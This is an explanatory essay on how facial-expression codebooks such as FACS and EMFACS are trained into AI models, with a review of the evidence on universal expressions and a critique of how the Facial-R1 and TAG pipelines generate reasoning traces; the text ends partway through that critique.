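# Training AI models on disputed expert categories, with facial expressions as the test case

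## Expert codebooks, facial coding and what it means to train them into a model

An expert codebook is a written set of categories and rules that trained people use to label cases. AI developers use codebooks to teach a model what to look for and what to call it. The model then inherits the codebook's ontology, meaning the things and relations assumed to exist. Where experts agree on the categories, this is an efficient way to pass on their knowledge, but some codebooks contain categories that scientists still dispute. Facial coding is the clearest case. Psychologists agree well on how to describe facial movements, but they have argued for decades about what those movements reveal about a person's emotions. Models that read faces learn from both descriptions of movement and interpretations of emotion, and the training data rarely separate the two.

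### One face at three levels

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS) splits visible facial movement into action units (AUs), numbered movements that each correspond to one muscle or a small group of muscles. The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published it in 1978, building on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. For a photograph of a woman with a lowered brow and pressed lips, a coder would write down 4 for the brow and 24 for the lips. Learning to code with FACS takes 50 to 100 hours of self-study, according to the Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System*, the web page that sells the manual.

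The code 4+24 contains no feeling. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review that is critical of the usual way of reading faces, call FACS "purely descriptive" and have little quarrel with it as a measurement. Expert coders, they report, approach a reliability of .80 for single action units. Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010), in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, found much the same in a collection of posed expressions that became a standard test for face-reading software. Two coders reached a kappa of 0.82 at the peak of an expression and 0.75 when they coded frame by frame. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect.)

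The second level assigns an emotion to the movements. EMFACS, short for Emotion FACS, is strictly a shortcut for coders, though people often credit it with this step. Coders using it scan a video for combinations of movements that may have emotional meaning and code only those, which still produces a string of action units. The disputed step comes next, when someone translates the string into an emotion using a list of what are called EMFACS prototypes, such as AU6 and AU12 (raised cheeks and lifted lip corners) for happiness.

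Expert codebooks also differ from one another. For anger, Barrett and colleagues compare the EMFACS combination with Darwin's 1872 description, a list Keltner and colleagues published in 2019, and a pattern Cordaro and colleagues derived in 2018 from expressions in five cultures. Lucey and colleagues used another rule for CK+. The woman's face does not fully match any of them.

| List for anger | Action units | Missing from 4+24 |
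|---|---|---|
| EMFACS | 4+5+7+23 | 5, 7, 23 |
| Darwin, in FACS codes | 4+5+24+38 | 5, 38 |
| Keltner and colleagues | 4+5+17+23+24 | 5, 17, 23 |
| Cordaro and colleagues | 4, 7 | 7 |
| CK+ | 23 and 24 both required | 23 |

(AU5 is a raised upper eyelid, AU7 a tightened lid, AU17 a raised chin, AU23 tightened lips and AU38 widened nostrils.)

A strict coder would therefore assign no emotion to the photograph, while a more relaxed one would probably call it anger, because most people picture an angry face with a lowered brow (AU4) and pressed lips (AU24). But a published list for pain also includes both AU4 and AU24, and one for confusion includes AU4.

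The third level is the woman's actual state. She may be angry, or she may have a headache or be reading small print. To find out, a researcher needs evidence from outside the face, which is hard to get. Barrett and colleagues found no measure of the body or the brain that reliably distinguishes instances of one emotion from instances of another. In practice, researchers ask people what they feel or assume that a situation produced a particular emotion.

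Barrett and colleagues use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a person's emotional state from her face. This requires P(anger | scowl), the probability that someone is angry given that she scowls, which can be very different from P(scowl | anger). Suppose, with invented figures, that a person is angry in 2 of every 100 moments, and that she scowls in 35% of the moments when she is angry and 10% of the others. She then scowls in about 10.5 of every 100 moments and is angry in 0.7 of those. She is therefore angry during one scowl in fifteen, even though she is more than three times as likely to scowl when angry as when not.

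### What a dataset label records

An emotion label in a dataset records what somebody decided a face shows, and CK+ is an unusually clear example. In the original database of 2000, participants posed facial displays at an experimenter's request, and the emotion labels recorded the request, whether or not the participant had carried it out. To fix this, Lucey and colleagues compared the action units in each clip with the Emotion Prediction Table in the FACS manual, first strictly and then allowing some extra or missing movements. They then watched the clip and judged whether it resembled the target emotion. Of 593 clips, 327 passed. The new labels are an improvement because readers can tell how they were assigned, but they record only that a clip fit the codebook and resembled the target emotion in a researcher's judgment. The participants were posing, so neither set of labels was based on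 what they felt.

For other datasets, annotators choose a word for each expression instead of coding action units. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) reports that the annotators of AffectNet, a large collection of face photographs, agree about 60% of the time. For *Chehre* (2026), 1,242 people at a North American university watched short videos of expressions and picked the best label for each. Their agreement was 0.305 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some dataset builders get cleaner labels by filtering the images. *AICA-Bench* (2026) instructed annotators to reject those "too emotionally ambiguous to support reliable labels". A model's high score on such a dataset doesn't show how well it would do on the rejected images.

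One recent benchmark, *EmoNet-Face* (2025), removes the third level. It consists of computer-generated portraits that psychology experts rated on 40 emotion categories. Nobody sat for the portraits, so there is no felt emotion to check the ratings against, but models can still be scored on how well they match the ratings. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, used the five categories on which the experts agree most. Two experts agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.468, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Eleven models that accept both images and text averaged 0.553 against a single expert when the researchers used the probability each model gave to "yes", and all eleven beat the second expert. This is good evidence that models can predict how experts rate faces, but it cannot show that they detect what people feel.

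The same is true of photographs of real people, where it is easier to overlook. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested twenty models on four widely used datasets. The best model reached 61.55% accuracy, meaning that it chose the dataset's label for that share of the images. Barrett and colleagues similarly complain that psychologists often call agreement among judges "accuracy".

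### How the categories get into a model

*Labels and Emotions* (Campolo, 2026) traces how Ekman's research programme came to have a format that suited machine learning long before anyone tried to combine the two. For a 1969 study, Ekman and his colleagues went through some 3,000 posed photographs, kept those that seemed to show only one emotion, and asked people in several countries to pick one of six emotion words for each picture. A first scoring scheme, from 1971, linked facial movements to emotions largely by the researchers' own intuition, which they checked by looking in a mirror and at each other. Its more careful successor, FACS, kept emotions out of the measurement. Ekman (1993) wrote that the evidence for universal expressions had both required and justified the years of work behind it, although other psychologists read that evidence differently.

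The trouble with FACS was how long it took. In 1992, a planning workshop for the US National Science Foundation brought emotion researchers together with computer scientists, including Terrence Sejnowski, a leading figure in neural networks. Ekman estimated at the workshop that one minute of facial movement took an hour to code. MPLab's *Feasibility Study*, a project history from a laboratory in San Diego, records that he and Sejnowski held a grant from the same foundation from 1992 to 1995. The grant's abstract, reproduced in the research database Grantome, describes a neural network whose output would correspond to action units. So the first plan was to automate the descriptive level, on which coders agree.

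The workshop's report also gave a still-useful explanation of how a network learns from labels. A face image of 30 by 30 pixels becomes 900 numbers, one for the greyness of each pixel. The network combines these numbers using adjustable weights and produces an output, say 0 or 1. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are worthless. A person has given each image a label, which is treated as the right answer. A program measures how far the output is from the label and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, a technique called backpropagation. It repeats this over many images until the error levels off, then tests the network on images it had held back. The report's example was telling male from female faces, but the same method can be applied to action units or emotions. The procedure never checks whether a label is true, and in a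 network trained on emotions, "anger" is just the name of one of the outputs.

According to Campolo, the two fields fitted so well because both worked with pictures of faces and short lists of labels. A participant in Ekman's experiments saw one photograph and chose one word, and a network of this kind needs one image, a closed list and one correct answer, so a trial could become a training example almost unchanged. The psychologists stood to gain cheap coding, and the computer scientists a well-defined task that could be scored. Both also had reason to prefer clear, posed faces. According to MPLab, work on automatic recognition before 2000 relied on expressions posed by subjects facing the camera. In a handbook chapter on automatic expression analysis, Tian and colleagues remark that most systems try to recognize a handful of prototypic expressions, which in everyday life "occur relatively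 infrequently".

Current models can also learn a codebook through text. Each training example contains a question, an answer and a reasoning trace, which is a written passage leading from the question to the answer. The model learns to predict the trace word by word, which adjusts its weights so that it becomes more likely to write such passages itself. In *Multimodal Video Emotion Recognition with Reliable Reasoning Priors*, for instance, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assign each emotion a set of action units, have Google's Gemini model write traces in those terms, and train a smaller model on the traces. A model trained this way learns to write arguments such as "lowered brow, therefore anger". The argument may or may not be what produces the answer, and *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) points out that most systems of this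 type have been tested only for accuracy or plausibility.

Training on rewards doesn't require example text for the model to copy. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Facial-R1* (2025), the score has one part for the action units, one for the emotion label (1 if correct, otherwise 0) and one for the layout of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained a model in a similar way on 360,000 images with questions, arguing that the task offers "verifiable ground-truth answers". Those answers are the datasets' labels, so the program rewards the model for matching an annotator's judgement, perhaps made years earlier and in a few seconds.

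A network computes many intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer, each called an internal variable, or latent. Usually nobody decides what a latent stands for, and it may respond to a shadow on the brow or to the camera angle. A designer can also train a latent to stand for a named concept, for example to be high whenever human coders marked AU4, and have the model compute the emotion from it. The name then reflects what the designer trained the latent to match, but the latent may also carry other information.

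### Four faults, and what more data can do about them

A model trained with a codebook can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies. The most familiar is careless coding, as when a coder misses the pressed lips in a blurred frame or types 14 for 24. The CK+ paper may contain an example. One caption gives the codes of an angry face as 4+5+15+17, although the paper's rule for anger requires both AU23 and AU24. In the same caption, the codes for a disgusted face lack the nose or upper-lip movement that the rule for disgust requires. Someone may have mixed up the captions.

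The link between two categories can also be wrong even when the coding is correct. Every coder sees AU4 and AU24 in the photograph, and the list leads them to anger, but the woman is concentrating. The movements are real, and anger is presumably a real category, but the rule connecting them fails in this case. Lucey and colleagues were aware of the ambiguity, since they describe AU4 as a component of "negative emotion or attention".

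Some faces show states that the codebook has no word for. AICA-Bench asks models to name an emotion from a list of six: joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. A model has to put a puzzled face under one of these, and may well choose anger because the brow is lowered. Bartlett, Donato and colleagues, including Ekman, noted in *Automating The Facial Action Coding System* that faces also show interest, boredom and confusion, as well as blends of emotions. Other languages have categories that English lacks. Barrett and colleagues mention *gigil*, the urge to pinch or squeeze something cute, and *liget*, an exuberant collective aggression. A longer list helps, but with the 40 categories of EmoNet-Face, the average agreement between two experts falls to 0.20. For interest, Hallmen and colleagues report an alpha slightly below zero, which is no better than chance.

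The hardest fault to see is a category that does not mark a real kind of thing, or does so only in some cultures. Annotators may apply the word "anger" consistently even if the events they group under it have little else in common. On one view that Barrett and colleagues describe, a person who is angry at an obstacle may scowl, laugh or keep a stoic face, depending on the situation, and none of these is the true expression from which the others deviate. A category can also be valid for only some populations. If most studies of healthy American adults found that scowls went together with anger, and only with anger, then a scowl would be an expression of anger in that population, but this would not justify applying the label to faces from elsewhere. Improving the link between AU4 and anger does not repair this fault, because the fault is in the category of anger itself.

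More data of the same sort helps with careless coding only. A little algebra shows why. Write an annotator's rating as

y = t + b + e

where t is the true value, b an error that all annotators share and e a slip peculiar to this one. If the slips are independent and have variance σ², the average of n ratings has a slip variance of σ²/n. With a hundred annotators the typical slip shrinks to a tenth of its size, and b stays exactly as it was. An error like b, which goes in the same direction each time, is a systematic error. Hallmen and colleagues' figures show the benefit of averaging: a single expert agrees with another at 0.468, while the mean of three experts agrees with a fourth at 0.563. But the yardstick here is the fourth expert. The average has moved towards what such experts generally say, and if they share a mistake it has moved towards that as well.

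If the codebook links an expression to the wrong emotion, the mistake is part of the shared error b, because every coder follows the same list. If a category is missing, annotators cannot record the right answer, however many of them there are. If the category itself is unsound, it is not clear that a true value t exists, and the average of the labels settles on a convention. A network trained on a million images that coders had labelled by the prototypes would learn the prototypes very well. Its accuracy on held-out images would also keep rising, because those labels come from the same list.

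Data could still help with the other three faults, but they must be of a different kind: people's own reports of what they felt, the situation around the face, free-text descriptions, and ratings from other cultures. These data also have weaknesses. Self-reports, as Barrett and colleagues point out, depend on people noticing an emotion and finding a word for it, and the word is likely to come from the disputed list.

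## The evidence for and against universal facial expressions

Psychologists who defend universal expressions claim less than their critics sometimes suggest. Ekman and others in the basic-emotion tradition hold that each of a few emotions has a typical facial configuration, the prototype, and that real expressions vary around it. An angry person may leave out one movement or add another. These psychologists attribute bigger departures, such as smiling while angry, to causes outside the emotion. The person may be suppressing the expression, following a display rule (a local convention about which feelings people may show, and to whom), or using a regional "dialect" of the face. The Paul Ekman Group, in a reply to Barrett on its website, points out that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions he had studied.

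Barrett and other critics regard the variation as part of how emotions work, since people move their faces in whatever way suits the situation. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but they deny that anyone can therefore infer anger from a scowl. The dispute is about how strong the connection is and whether it is equally strong everywhere.

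Barrett and colleagues propose four tests. Reliability is how often the expected face appears when people feel the emotion (agreement between coders, often also called reliability, is a different measure). Specificity is how rarely that face appears when they don't feel it. A result should also generalize across situations and populations, and it should be valid, meaning that separate evidence shows the person was in that state. They write that validity is almost never tested. For reliability and specificity, they adapt thresholds from the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, under which 70% to 90% is strong evidence, 40% to 69% is moderate and 20% to 39% is weak.

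Most of the famous experiments studied perception by asking observers to look at a face and name an emotion. Production studies, in which researchers provoke an emotion and record the person's facial movements, are fewer and much harder to run.

### What observers see in a face

In 1971, Ekman and Friesen reported on 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore, a people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea who had had little contact with Western media. An experimenter told each participant a short story, such as one in which a man's child has died and he feels sad, then showed them three photographs of posed faces (two if the participant was a child) and asked which one matched the story. For most emotions, the Fore chose the expected face far more often than chance would predict, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Ekman and Friesen also asked people there to show how they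 would look in such situations. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* that American observers recognized these poses with high accuracy.

The photograph task gave participants a good deal of help. Someone shown a smile, a scowl and a pout can pick the smile knowing only that the story is a happy one. Over several rounds, she can also rule out faces she has already used. The story also supplies the category, because it implies that losing a child brings a certain feeling and that one of these faces matches it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether she would have divided up the faces that way on her own.

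In a study published in 2014, Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues asked members of the Himba, a herding people in Namibia, to sort photographs of posed faces into piles by feeling, without giving them stories or emotion words. The 26 adults who did this did not produce the six piles that the prototypes predict. When Himba participants described the faces, they often named an action, such as smiling, looking or smelling, where Americans usually named a feeling. Yet they rarely mixed pleasant faces with unpleasant ones, so they did see part of what Americans see in these faces. The same team later used stories and photographs again with the Hadza of Tanzania, but selected the incorrect options so that participants could not identify the correct one by pleasantness alone. Support for universality was again much weaker than in the early studies.

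Barrett and colleagues also describe a more direct disagreement. In the 1960s, Ekman photographed the Fore as they went about their day and assigned an emotion to each face based on what he knew of the situation. Decades later, other researchers showed the same photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea. The islanders agreed with Ekman's labels no more often than expected by chance, whether they used their own words or chose from nine options. The samples were small (32 and 24 adolescents), and the islanders' ratings of how pleasant or agitated the people looked did largely match American ratings. In related work, Trobrianders read the wide-eyed, gasping face, the prototype for fear, as a threat.

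These experiments don't show how well any particular list of action units predicts what observers will say, which matters to anyone who wants to build a list into a model. Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023), in *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, measured this for seven published lists. They generated animated faces that performed random combinations of action units. Sixty Western and sixty East Asian participants each judged 2,400 of them, choosing one of six emotions or "do not know". To get a prediction from a list, the researchers treated both the face and the list as points in a space with one axis per action unit, and computed the cosine of the angle between them. If every movement is either fully present or absent, this comes to

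similarity = shared action units / √(units in the face × units in the list)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when nothing overlaps. A further step turns the six similarities into probabilities.

For example, the photograph of the woman with a lowered brow and pressed lips is coded 4+24. Darwin's list for anger, 4+5+24+38, shares two units with it, so the similarity is 2/√(2 × 4), or 0.71. The table gives the results for five of the lists, including one that Jack and colleagues derived from observers' responses in 2014. None of the other four emotions scores highest in any row.

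| List | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 0.71 | 0 |
| Keltner and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Cordaro and colleagues, core pattern | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cordaro and colleagues, reference list | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Jack and colleagues | 0 | 0.63 |

The woman is angry according to Darwin and sad according to Jack and colleagues, and one list cannot decide.

Snoek and colleagues scored the lists using AUROC. For anger, AUROC is the probability that a face a participant called angry gets a higher anger score than one the participant did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average over all lists and emotions was 0.68, with surprise at 0.76 and fear at only 0.57. The list by Jack and colleagues averaged 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the one by Keltner and colleagues.

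No list could score perfectly, because participants often gave different labels to the same animation and a fixed list can make only one prediction for each face. Snoek and colleagues estimated from these disagreements that the best achievable score was 0.88. The lists scored well below that. They predicted Western participants' labels better than East Asian participants' labels for disgust, fear and surprise, but the reverse was true for happiness. The researchers then removed action units from each list one at a time to see which improved its predictions and which worsened them, and built improved lists for each culture. On new faces and new participants, the typical gain for anger was 0.12, and the gap between cultures disappeared.

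The published lists are rough but usable guides to how people label a face, and data can improve them. Recordings of real people give similar results. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports that action units accounted for 73% of the variation in correct identification for happiness, 65% for anger and 38% for fear. The best predictors of anger were AU4, AU7 and AU23, three of the four units in the EMFACS prototype. Snoek and colleagues used animated faces, which, like the EmoNet-Face portraits, have no emotions behind them, so their test covers only how people label faces.

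If expressions have local dialects, people should be best at reading faces from their own culture. A much-cited 2002 meta-analysis, based mostly on posed photographs, found an in-group advantage of about 9%. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues looked for this advantage again in *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (2025), with 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese participants. The people in their video clips first talked about times they had felt each of eight emotions, then posed them. Each participant watched 64 silent clips, half from each country and half posed, and picked one of the eight emotions for each.

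Cong and colleagues didn't find the in-group advantage they had predicted for both groups. Dutch participants beat Chinese participants on both the Dutch and the Chinese poses, and both groups found the Chinese poses easier to read. With spontaneous clips, Dutch participants did slightly better than Chinese participants on Dutch faces, and there was no significant difference on Chinese faces. If the researchers had tested only Chinese participants, they would have seen better results on Chinese faces and could have reported an in-group advantage that wasn't there. The differences between cultures were also larger for posed clips than for spontaneous ones.

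Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. The researchers excluded clips that viewers from the same culture had not recognized above chance in earlier work. This left 255 posed Chinese clips but only 147 spontaneous ones, so the hardest spontaneous faces were probably missing. Participants also had to choose one word per face. Cong and colleagues suggest that this suits Western viewers, who tend to link an expression to a single inner state, whereas East Asian viewers more often see several emotions in a face at once. If so, the Dutch participants' higher scores may reflect the test format rather than greater skill at reading people.

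### What faces do when people feel something

The broadest count of production studies in the review by Barrett and colleagues comes from a 2018 meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. The average correlation between the intensity of an emotion and the intensity of the expected face was .31. By the thresholds above, this is weak evidence of reliability. An earlier version of the analysis, which also included studies that measured only single movements from a prototype, found even weaker evidence for complete prototypes.

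In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) separately analyzed the studies that used FACS to measure full expressions. In those studies, they found an average effect size of .13 for the co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted face, and concluded that there was no meaningful association.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analyses. They reported that the association was about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in social and personality psychology. They argued that it would have been larger still if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not excluded some relevant studies, such as those on amusement. Both conclusions are defensible because they answer different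 questions. A correlation of .31 is respectable for psychology and is good evidence that faces and emotions are connected. But it leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained, so it is a poor basis for inferring what one person feels from her face.

Defenders of the prototypes can also fairly object that low reliability may come from weak experiments. A researcher who shows people a film clip and sees no scowls may have failed to make anyone angry. Nobody can rule this out without an independent measure of anger.

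Sport avoids part of this problem, since few people doubt that a winner is happy. Barrett and colleagues cite two field studies of winning judo fighters that looked for the Duchenne smile, which combines AU6 and AU12 and is reputed to be the sign of genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners showed it in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Interaction with the audience predicted the smile better than a fighter's self-reported happiness did. But researchers who studied 84 athletes at the 2004 Athens Olympics found that reactions to victory and defeat looked much alike across cultures. Winners all over the world might well smile mainly at other people, which would fit both sets of findings.

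Much of the disagreement may come from mixing posed and spontaneous expressions. Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 articles comparing how people from different cultures produce expressions, and found that spontaneous expressions varied less across cultures than posed ones. When posing, people from different cultures often shared the core movements but added cultural variations. One study of 108 students from five countries found 104 of these "accents" across 22 emotions, including an open-mouthed pucker of the lips that was more common in India for positive emotions. Gallant and colleagues suggest that spontaneous expressions are largely automatic, whereas people pose deliberately, drawing on what they have learned.

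The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Only four of the articles were about posed expressions alone, and just one compared posed and spontaneous expressions in the same study, for anger and disgust among Chinese and Dutch students. Some of the spontaneous samples also seem to appear twice in the review: two articles describe 72 infants of 11 months (36 of them girls), two describe 98 Hmong American and European American students, and two describe the 84 Olympic athletes. Spontaneous expressions also differed somewhat between cultures. In a 1972 study, Japanese and American students made similar faces at a stressful film, but when a high-status experimenter was present, the Japanese students covered their feelings with a smile. A study of 740,984 participants in 12 countries found more brow furrowing (AU4) in individualist cultures, which matters for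 any list that treats AU4 as a sign of anger.

Expressions that are the same across cultures don't necessarily reveal emotions, either. In one of the infant studies, researchers held the babies' arms down to provoke anger and showed them a growling toy gorilla to provoke fear. American, Japanese and Chinese infants reacted with much the same facial expressions, which counts in favour of universality in Gallant and colleagues' table. But the researchers found no clear relationship between the two emotions and particular facial configurations.

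Barrett and colleagues also compared posed and spontaneous faces by how closely each matched the prototypes. When students from several countries posed the expressions they believed they made, the match was moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise. Spontaneous faces often matched much less closely. Posed faces therefore come closer to the expert lists, but they also vary more from place to place if Gallant and colleagues are right. This complicates the use of datasets such as CK+, which consist largely of poses. A model that uses them is trained on faces of people trying to look angry, who may have been guided by the same ideas about anger that went into the list.

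The most informative test would be to record what people in remote societies do with their faces when they are actually angry or afraid. As of 2019, Barrett and colleagues had found no study that measured this, and none of the 21 articles in the 2026 review measures it either. The research with the Fore, the Himba and the Trobrianders was almost entirely about how people interpret faces.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2020, Alan Cowen and colleagues used one neural network to rate 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries, and others to identify the context, such as a wedding or a sports event. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. The study's strengths are its scale and its use of faces filmed outside the laboratory. The main objection is that the network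 was trained on annotations in English, so it applied English speakers' categories, such as "awe" and "triumph", to every country and could not show whether people elsewhere divide up expressions differently. The annotations alone can't easily explain why the same expressions occur in similar contexts in distant regions, so there is probably still some regularity in behaviour. However, the videos don't record what the people in them felt.

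*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) comes closer to measuring feelings. It uses 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan to identify 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. The researchers also had a network estimate 31 action units in one frame per second, averaged the results over each video, and compared them with the predictions of earlier lists. Averaging discards the order and timing of the movements, which Snoek and colleagues consider important for how people interpret a face. Still, the study suggests that faces carry more information about experience than a search for six fixed patterns would find.

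### From a scowl back to anger

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reverse inference from a scowl to anger is right:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people are angry at a given moment, and that 30% of angry people scowl, as do 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, 50 are angry, and 15 of those scowl. Of the 950 who are not angry, 47.5 scowl on average. So 15 of the 62.5 scowling people, or 24%, are angry.

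Here, a scowl raises the probability of anger from 5% to 24%, but a program that reported anger whenever it saw a scowl would still be wrong about three times out of four. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Scowling people who are angry |
|---|---|
| As above | 24% |
| All angry people scowl | 51% |
| Only 1% of other people scowl | 61% |
| Half of all people are angry | 86% |

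Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% would help more than perfect reliability would. Yet researchers know least about the rate of false alarms. Barrett and colleagues note that most published studies don't report how often the expected face appears without the emotion, so the meta-analyses they cite give no overall figure for specificity.

The thresholds for strong evidence are also lenient. A scowl with 90% reliability and 90% specificity would easily pass both tests. But if 5% of people are angry, 45 angry people and 95 others in every 1,000 would scowl, so a scowl would mean anger only 32% of the time. These probabilities are easy to confuse. In one figure of their review, Barrett and colleagues define "positive predictive value" as the probability that an angry person is scowling, which is reliability. The term normally means the probability that a scowling person is angry.

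The last row of the table resembles an experiment in which half the faces are meant to show anger. In such an experiment, a scowl is strong evidence of anger, and a model tested on those faces will look accurate. The same model would be far less accurate in an office or on a train, where few people are angry at any moment, even if the faces were just as easy to read.

### Two views that hardly anyone holds

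The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, argues that each camp has mostly refuted a view that the other doesn't hold. Ekman argued against the view, which he attributed to anthropologists such as Margaret Mead, that expressions are pure social convention, with no correlation across cultures. Barrett argues against the view that everyday concepts such as anger correspond one to one with innate patterns of behaviour. Any correlation above zero refutes the first view, and any correlation that is less than perfect refutes the second. The real correlations are in between, so both camps can study a remote society and find evidence against the view they oppose.

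Byrnes also explains why they favour different experiments. Telling people stories about anger and then asking them to pick the angry face is a sensible way to disprove that expressions are arbitrary, because any result above chance is enough, but it is a bad way to find out whether people already had a concept like anger, since the experimenter has just taught them one. If people who sort faces freely don't make six piles, that is evidence against six universal concepts. But they may have sorted by something else that struck them as more important, and their own faces may still follow the same patterns as everyone else's.

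This rests on a distinction between innate behaviours and the concepts people use to sort them, which Byrnes compares to anatomy. Human hands have much the same structure everywhere, but languages divide the body differently, and one Amazonian language has an ordinary word for the bump at the base of the thumb. He thinks that Ekman is talking mainly about innate behaviours, such as the Duchenne smile, and that Barrett is talking about concepts learned during life. Given the infant study, innate movements might not correspond to fear and anger either, so the claim about innate behaviours needs its own evidence.

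Barrett objected that Byrnes had caricatured the view she opposes, and that she also rejects weaker claims than the one he described. He added a note to say so. Barrett has sometimes described the opposing view just as starkly herself. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Was Darwin Wrong About Emotions?*, she describes it as the view that "people scowl only when they're angry". But in the 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues dispute a more moderate claim, that a prototype is reliable and specific enough to diagnose an emotion. They grant that few if any scientists think all instances of anger are alike, and they quote Keltner and Cordaro, who work in the basic-emotion tradition, denying any one-to-one correspondence.

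Many people outside psychology have believed that facial expressions of emotion are universal. Barrett and colleagues found Microsoft's website advertising software that detected eight states, including contempt and neutral, which it described as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Byrnes's reconciliation works well on whether faces and emotions are connected at all, but it doesn't settle how strong the connection must be before a program may act on it. On that question, the production studies support Barrett.

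### Which part of a codebook the evidence touches

None of this is evidence against describing faces in action units. Critics and defenders of universal expressions both use FACS, and much of the evidence against the prototypes exists only because coders recorded facial movements separately from emotions.

The step from movements to an emotion label has moderate support. The experiments with the Fore, Snoek and colleagues' test and the Dutch and Chinese study show that observers' choices are far from random, at least when they choose from a list. To predict which word annotators will pick, a developer can reasonably start from the prototypes, preferably adjusted for each culture. The Himba and Trobriand results are more troubling because they cast doubt on the words themselves. If people don't sort faces by anger, sadness and disgust until someone gives them those categories, a better list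 of movements for each category won't help.

Only the production studies provide direct evidence about what a person feels. Gallant and colleagues' finding about spontaneous expressions is partly relevant, but it mainly suggests that one list might work for several populations, and does not show whether that list is right about emotions. The *Nature* study connects faces with events rather than feelings. For a model that claims to detect anger in the person on the screen, the relevant figures are the 22% average for expected faces and the false-alarm rate, which most researchers never reported.

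## How facial codebooks enter a model's reasoning

When a model outputs only the word "anger", users can't tell whether it relied on a lowered brow or on the lighting. Models that accept both images and text can also explain their answers, but Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) complain in *TAG* that these explanations are often fluent stories with little connection to the face. They want the model to reason in action units instead. Each action unit belongs to a particular place on the face, so a model that mentions a lowered brow can also give the brow's coordinates. A person can then look at that spot, and a program can compare the coordinates with the output of separate detection software, neither of which is possible with a sentence like "he seems troubled".

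This is a good argument for the descriptive level, where human coders largely agree. But a reasoning trace also has to get from the movements to an emotion, which is the disputed step. Facial-R1, from November 2025, and TAG (Thinking with Action Unit Grounding), from February 2026, show in detail how developers teach a model to do this. Developers built both by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, first on written traces and then with rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained UniFER the same way, using 360,000 images, but gave no reward for action units, which makes it a useful comparison.

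### Traces that have to end at the dataset's label

Training on traces requires many of them, so Lin and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, write them. The resulting dataset, TAG-310k, contains 318,269 traces for images from three datasets. AffectNet supplied 87% of the images, and FERPlus and RAF-DB supplied the rest. The larger model first screened the images, with instructions to keep only faces whose expression was "reasonably clear and not ambiguous" and to reject an image when in doubt. A detector then listed the active action units in each image, and a second program drew a box around the part of the face where each one occurs. The prompt for writing the trace included the three units with the highest confidence. For about 21% of the images, the detector identified no action units with confidence, and the developers have a separate prompt for writing traces without them.

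Usually, the larger model had to begin with a general impression, choose regions to inspect, copy each region's box from the list, describe the movement there and finish with one of seven labels. If the label matched the dataset's, the trace went into the collection. If it didn't, a program removed the wrong label from the options and prompted the larger model for a new trace.

Suppose the dataset labels the woman with the lowered brow and pressed lips as sad. The larger model first writes a trace that ends in anger. The program removes anger and asks again with the remaining six labels, and this time the trace ends in disgust. On the third attempt, with five labels left, the trace ends in sadness. The program keeps this trace and discards the other two. It never removes the dataset's label, so after six wrong answers that label would be the only one left. The procedure can therefore produce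 an argument for any label on any face, including happiness if an annotator had chosen that label for this woman.

Lin and colleagues prefer this method to showing the larger model the right answer, and they consider the resulting explanations more faithful. That is reasonable when the larger model's first answer is correct, because it generated the explanation before the label was confirmed. After a rejection, though, it has to justify a different label because its preferred one was marked wrong.

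Lin and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and when the paper came out, the project's official GitHub repository, *FER_TAG*, still listed the data as to be released. A rough estimate is possible because Zhang and colleagues tested the same larger model on AffectNet's test images, where it chose the dataset's label only 34% of the time. The images in TAG-310k are clearer, and a high proportion of them show happy faces, which models find easier, so the model probably matched the label on its first attempt more often than that. Even so, a large part of the collection probably consists of second or later attempts.

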